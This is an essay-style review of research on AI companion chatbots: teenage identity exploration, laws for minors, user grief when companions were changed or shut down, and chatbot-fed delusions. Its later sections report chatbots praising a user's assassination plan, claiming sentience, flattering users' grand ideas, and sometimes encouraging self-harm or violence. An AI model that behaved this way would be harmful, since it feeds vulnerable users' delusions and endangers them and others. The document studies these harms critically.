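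The evidence about LGBTQ users is suggestive but limited. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 227 forum threads about Replika, in which about 11% of the threads (roughly 25) included a comment on using it to explore "nonheteronormative interactions". This shows that some people use Replika in this way, but not how many, how old they are or what they concluded. The Character.AI user who tried out he/him pronouns is a clearer example of identity exploration, but he is one person. For someone whose family would throw them out, exploring an identity in private may be worthwhile even if they don't reach a conclusion.

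Young people explored identities through invented characters long before chatbots, in fan fiction, costume play and online role-playing games. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, argues that role-play with AI differs because it lacks other players and shared rules. A boy playing a cruel prince in a game with friends can tell he has gone too far when someone stops laughing, whereas on Character.AI he may get a more elaborate scene. Bhat's survey of 344 Character.AI users found people projecting their own identities onto the characters, as well as compulsive use, confused boundaries and role-play that re-enacted trauma. Bhat analyzed the anonymous responses for themes, so the survey is better evidence that these experiences occur than of how common they are.

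Bhat also searched Character.AI for its most popular characters. A search for "boyfriend" turned up a murderer and another character who was aggressive and possessive. A search for "girlfriend" turned up an ex who was rude but secretly wanted the user back. A teenager who uses the app to find out what sort of partner she is will often be choosing from stock characters like these. She may not notice that this limits her exploration, because each conversation seems to follow her lead. Romantic fiction has always offered teenagers bad boyfriends too, but most teenagers have friends who read the same books and laugh about them together.

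### Exploration without consequences

In *Crafting the 'I'*, Looti and Abd-alazim (2026) argue against AI companions on the grounds of adolescent development. They start from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's idea that young people need a "moratorium", a period in which they can try out roles before settling on any. They argue that people form a self through friction and negotiation with others who have minds of their own. Someone who mainly talks to an endlessly supportive companion could end up with a fragile self that expects constant affirmation, and with little practice at compromise.

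Their argument is theoretical, and it overstates how perfect companions are. They credit products like Replika with flawless recall of every preference, but Smith and colleagues cite users who had to keep reminding Replika of their names. Not all companions are agreeable either, as the possessive boyfriend shows. But his resistance is only part of the fiction. If the user tires of it, she can delete his reply or start again, and she doesn't have to face him at school afterward.

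Erikson's idea also partly counts in the companions' favour, because society holds off the consequences during a moratorium. A student can try a term of philosophy or a year of being a punk without committing to it permanently, so the low stakes of talking to a chatbot are not a fault in themselves. The more serious worry is that nothing about talking to a chatbot brings the exploration to an end. University courses have deadlines, partners eventually ask for commitment, and parents stop paying the rent. A chatbot will keep helping a student decide between law and nursing for as long as she likes.

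Many users get bored well before that. Smith and colleagues cite a two-week study in which new Replika users talked to it for about 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day onward. Other studies found similar declines. The participants mostly had no particular need for a companion, and the chatbots were less capable than current ones. Still, boredom may keep more teenagers from exploring endlessly than any design feature does.

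The psychologist Koen Luyckx and colleagues (2008) distinguished productive exploration, in which people look into alternatives or examine a choice they have made, from ruminative exploration, in which they keep worrying about the same choice without resolving it. Young people who ruminate tend to be more distressed. A chatbot could support either kind of exploration. It can tell a student what nurses do on a night shift, which she may never have considered, or discuss her doubts about nursing every night for a month. A study that only counted how many options she had discussed would score both as exploration.

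Commitment that comes too easily is also a risk. Looti and Abd-alazim call one version of this "expressive foreclosure", in which a young person finds that a chatbot puts her feelings into words better than she can, and adopts its voice before she has developed her own. They think the struggle to find the right words helps to form the self. This is plausible for a letter to an estranged father, but much less so for a caption under a holiday photo. Teenagers have also always borrowed words from songs. But a song has the same words for every listener, so a teenager has to work out which lines fit her, which she doesn't have to do when a chatbot writes lines to fit her.

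### Following young people over time

Researchers need to follow young people over time to find out whether chatbots affect identity formation. The Jed Foundation's survey shows why a single questionnaire is not enough. Students who used AI when in emotional distress had poorer mental health and were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that AI use might contribute to these problems, or that distressed students might be more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved, said that preliminary data from other research suggest both explanations are true.

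Neither finding concerns identity. Du and Yu's survey of student writers used a more suitable method, which could be applied to identity with scales of exploration and commitment. Researchers could survey several thousand 15-year-olds every six months until they are 20, and check whether students who used a chatbot for personal decisions more than usual in one period became more or less committed in the next. Comparing each student with her own average would remove the effect of stable differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to worry, but not the effect of events. For example, a break-up could make a girl both talk to ChatGPT every night and doubt what she wants from life.

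Such a study would also need to run for a long time. If about half of young people stay in the same identity status over several years, few will change within six months, and a short study could easily miss a real effect. Higher commitment would not necessarily be a good result, because a student who accepted ChatGPT's first suggestion would also score high on commitment. Researchers would also have to measure exploration, and ideally ask her why she had chosen nursing and what would change her mind.

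### Rules for minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers users of all ages and also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

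These rules address safety but do little for self-authorship. A 15-year-old can know she is talking to software and still accept its explanation of why she loses friends.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age to distort their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a companion that played on a teenager's fear of being alone to keep her talking, if a regulator could show the harm. It almost certainly would not cover a companion that gave her a mistaken idea of her own character.

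It seems hard for a law to directly stop companions from giving teenagers mistaken ideas about their characters, since parents and teachers do this all the time. A narrower rule might work, such as requiring companions to let young users see and delete the notes kept about them. A 17-year-old girl could then at least find out that the system still describes her as "afraid of conflict" because of something she said at 14.

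## Cases of companion loss and of delusion

Even if a law let a 17-year-old see and delete her companion's notes, the company could still change the companion's personality overnight or shut it down. Several companies have done this to systems that people had confided in for months, and users' reactions are good evidence of what they had relied on. Much more rarely, people have lost touch with reality while a chatbot encouraged their delusions. Neither kind of event is typical, but both make it a little easier to tell how much of a person's story depends on the chatbot, which is hard to see in ordinary use.

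### Replika's 2023 update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content from the app. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had acted as romantic partners now answered advances with "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

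In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", users' sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and their share of all posts rose from a quarter to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total. Upset people post more than contented ones, so these figures don't measure how many users suffered.

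To test causation, De Freitas and colleagues asked users of various AI companions to imagine an update and rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning |
|---|---|---|
| 320 users | No change | 8 |
| 320 users | Companion turns cold | 51 |
| 320 users | Companion turns cold, but users can go back to the old version | 39 |
| 302 users | No change | 14 |
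| 302 users | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| 302 users | Companion can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 40 |

The change in the last row is a technical improvement, but people expected to mourn it about as much as a companion turning cold in a way they could reverse. People often predict their own feelings poorly, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

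The imagined companion was colder but otherwise thought and acted as before, so it presumably still remembered everything. Participants were mourning a change in how it treated them. This fits earlier research cited by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people judged whether someone was still the same person more by morality and personality than by memory.

### Soulmate and GPT-4o

When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, users lost their companions altogether. They had a few days' warning, and Jaime Banks, who studies how people communicate with machines at Syracuse University, used that time to set up a study in which she surveyed about 60 users. According to the university, a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that one man told her he felt he was losing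 the love of his life. The users knew their companions were software but said their own feelings were real.

How users coped with losing a companion depended partly on what they thought it was, according to Banks's research as summarized by Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Some thought of the companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data, and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it could exist only on Soulmate and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died.

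Lai's own study concerns GPT-4o, a general model that many people used as a companion. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, OpenAI restored it within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the August 2025 protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" because users can't move such a companion to another company's product.

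Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign, up to March 2026, for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned how it talked or how good its replies were, and only 11% mentioned personalized support or a shared history. A post could count under two reasons. Both studies are poor guides to what most users felt, because they cover people who joined a public campaign, and 381 accounts wrote all the posts in Lai's sample.

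### A partner, a record or a view of oneself

Going by Wu's figures, people seem to have missed a partner far more than a record of their past. But ChatGPT users could still open their old conversations after GPT-4o had gone, so they had little reason to protest about losing them. Soulmate's users were in a different position, because when an app closes, people lose any conversations they haven't saved.

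However, a record did not always bring a companion back. Some members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* tried to rebuild their companions on GPT-5 with written instructions about personality and style. Some succeeded, but one wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves" on the new model.

Users may also have lost a particular view of themselves. Suppose the man who left chemistry talked to GPT-4o for a year, and it often told him, warmly, that he leaves jobs once he has stopped learning. In February, a new model with the same notes takes over, but it describes his three departures more drily and asks whether he was avoiding something. He still has the record, yet he may no longer feel like the curious person GPT-4o described. If he can defend the old description to his sister, it had become his own, but his belief probably depended on the chatbot if it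 disappears as soon as the model changes.

None of these studies asked people to describe themselves before and after a loss, so we don't know how often this happens. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a post that at least shows it is possible. A married man had role-played as a prince with a female knight who protected him, and he found a peace and freedom there that he did not always feel in real life. He uninstalled the app because he was thinking about that world constantly. That meant giving up his role as the prince as well as the knight, and he felt empty afterwards.

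Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities. People who ended the relationship themselves, as this man did, showed more closure than people whose companion a company had changed. Those who believed a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix the companion. In the experiment, the chance to go back reduced mourning, but participants imagined a company that simply offered the old version, whereas the people on Reddit had to keep rewriting instructions without knowing whether anything would work.

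### Who controls the record

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. The company was facing a lawsuit from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide after months of talking to one of its characters. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes young users' panic and grief at losing the only "person" who listened to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but note that some users called it "absolute hell".

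A company also holds the record of what its users have said, and someone else could acquire that record. A bankrupt companion app, for example, could sell its users' chats along with the rest of the business.

If an adult had used a character to talk through her divorce, the record would survive, but a company she had never chosen would hold it. She could burn a paper diary if she regretted what she had written in it. She could save a copy of her chats in case the app closed, but that would not stop anyone from selling the company's copy. Leaving minors' data out of the sale would protect their privacy, but a 17-year-old might then be unable to read what she had said about herself at 15, unless she had saved it elsewhere.

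Some users try to protect a companion from the company that runs it, and in a few cases fear of the company has become part of a delusion. Moore, Anthis and colleagues describe people who devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one session to the next. One of them came to believe that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle armed and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered, and nobody was hurt. In October 2023, a judge at the Old Bailey sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

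According to press reports from the court, Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his purpose wise. He believed they would be together after death. Osler uses the case to illustrate how a user can get a chatbot to confirm almost any story.

Chail saw himself as avenging the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he took part of his self-image from *Star Wars*. His story had a clear cause and theme because it linked a historical wrong to a present mission and a planned ending. A delusional account of one's life can be highly coherent, often more so than a true one, because nothing in it happens by chance.

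Sarai does not seem to have given him the idea. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. The court also heard that he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, which made him vulnerable to the companion's influence. Sarai appeared to encourage the attack but later told him that his purpose was to live. Sarai may have made him surer of a plan he already had, but we cannot tell from one case whether he would have gone to Windsor without the companion.

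### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on whole chat histories, whereas court reports quote a few messages. The histories came from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many were recruited through a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs held 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

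Nine of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Four people felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt watched. The researchers had a language model check every message for 28 features, and the table shows some of the most common.

| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
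| Chatbot summarizes what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The first row is the most relevant to people's life stories, because a chatbot that tells a user his idea will make him rich and famous is also telling him who he is. Summaries are much more ordinary, since most chatbots produce them for everyone. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, so we cannot tell from the table which of these features are unusual.

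After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages, and about four times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages of romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to talk about love.

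The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. One participant died by suicide. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in another 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

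Moore and colleagues checked every message in these two categories by hand because the subject was so serious. Of the 133 messages the model labelled as violent thoughts, only 82 (62%) expressed them. They checked only samples of messages for the other features, so those percentages may also be too high.

### How a delusion might grow

Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, review published cases and propose a feedback loop between user and model:

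- Someone who is anxious, low or isolated has a strange experience or feeling and looks for an explanation.
- They suggest one to a chatbot, which agrees and adds detail.
- They take the agreement as confirmation, and their next message treats the detailed version as fact.
- The chatbot builds on that version, while the person sees less of anyone who might offer a more ordinary explanation.

The way language models work makes the third and fourth steps plausible. A model continues the conversation it receives, so each message about a secret mission makes further messages about it more likely. With persistent memory, the mission can also reappear as background in a new conversation.

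A chatbot's agreement could mislead even a careful person. Suppose, hypothetically, that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a series of coincidences is a message meant for her. She assumes that her chatbot would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. On that assumption, each agreement should double her odds, so five agreements raise them from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78%. But if the chatbot agrees with whatever she says, its agreement is not evidence, and her estimate should still be 10%.

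This explains how someone could acquire a false belief, but psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. The woman in the example would go back to 10% once she learned that the chatbot always agrees, whereas a person with a delusion might decide that whoever told her so was part of the plot.

### A life as the plot of a novel

The BBC has also reported a suggestion that a model may treat a user's life like the plot of a novel. Models learn from a great deal of fiction, in which a hero who notices strange coincidences is usually right to be suspicious. If a man writes that a grey car has followed him home three times, a friend would probably say that lots of people drive grey cars, but a model following the pattern of a thriller might try to explain who is in the car.

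In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) offer a philosophical account that fits this suggestion, arguing that people who talk to companions are usually playing a game of make-believe, much as readers do with a novel. Most users know this. One woman with a ChatGPT boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, although his effects on her life were. But a novel's text is fixed, whereas a chatbot and its user make up the story together, and the user can bring in real people and events. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies share moral responsibility for foreseeable harm because, unlike a novelist with a book, they can monitor and change a chatbot after releasing it.

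Problems start when the user comes to believe the story and the chatbot continues it. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A reader of the log might struggle to identify the day on which the participant stopped pretending. The model that labelled the messages also had difficulty distinguishing role-play from sincere statements.

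This is still a guess about how models work. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same account of the grey car many times, introduced sometimes as a short story and sometimes as something that happened today. If ordinary explanations were equally rare in its responses to both versions, the guess would be much more plausible.

### Illness, chatbot or both

People with psychosis have built new technology into their delusions for over a century. An account from 1919 describes patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires. A delusion about ChatGPT could therefore be a familiar illness with modern content. Tong and colleagues list this possibility alongside three others: AI-related stress triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person, a chatbot strengthens an exaggerated idea that falls short of psychosis, or a mood disorder produces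 delusions that happen to be about AI. They say existing reports are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and use the term "AI-induced psychosis" only as a provisional label.

Their review relies heavily on cases from newspapers and magazines, which tend to pick dramatic ones. Evidence from clinics is only starting to appear. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for their own participants, so it is unclear how many had been ill before. Their sample also mostly left out people who still believed their delusions, because such people are unlikely to volunteer for a study of psychological harm.

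Still, a user can ask a chatbot whether he is right and get an answer, which a patient in 1919 could not get from the influencing machine. The logs contain many answers that a worried relative would never have given. Prior illness does not make those answers harmless, since they may do the most harm to people who are already ill.

Researchers could help settle how much the chatbots contributed by finding the first mention of each delusional idea in the logs and noting whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. Moore and colleagues are studying which of the two tends to drive such beliefs forward. If users nearly always introduce the idea, chatbots are probably reinforcing delusions more often than starting them. Researchers would also need the logs of people who raised a similar idea and then dropped it, to see what the chatbot had said to them.
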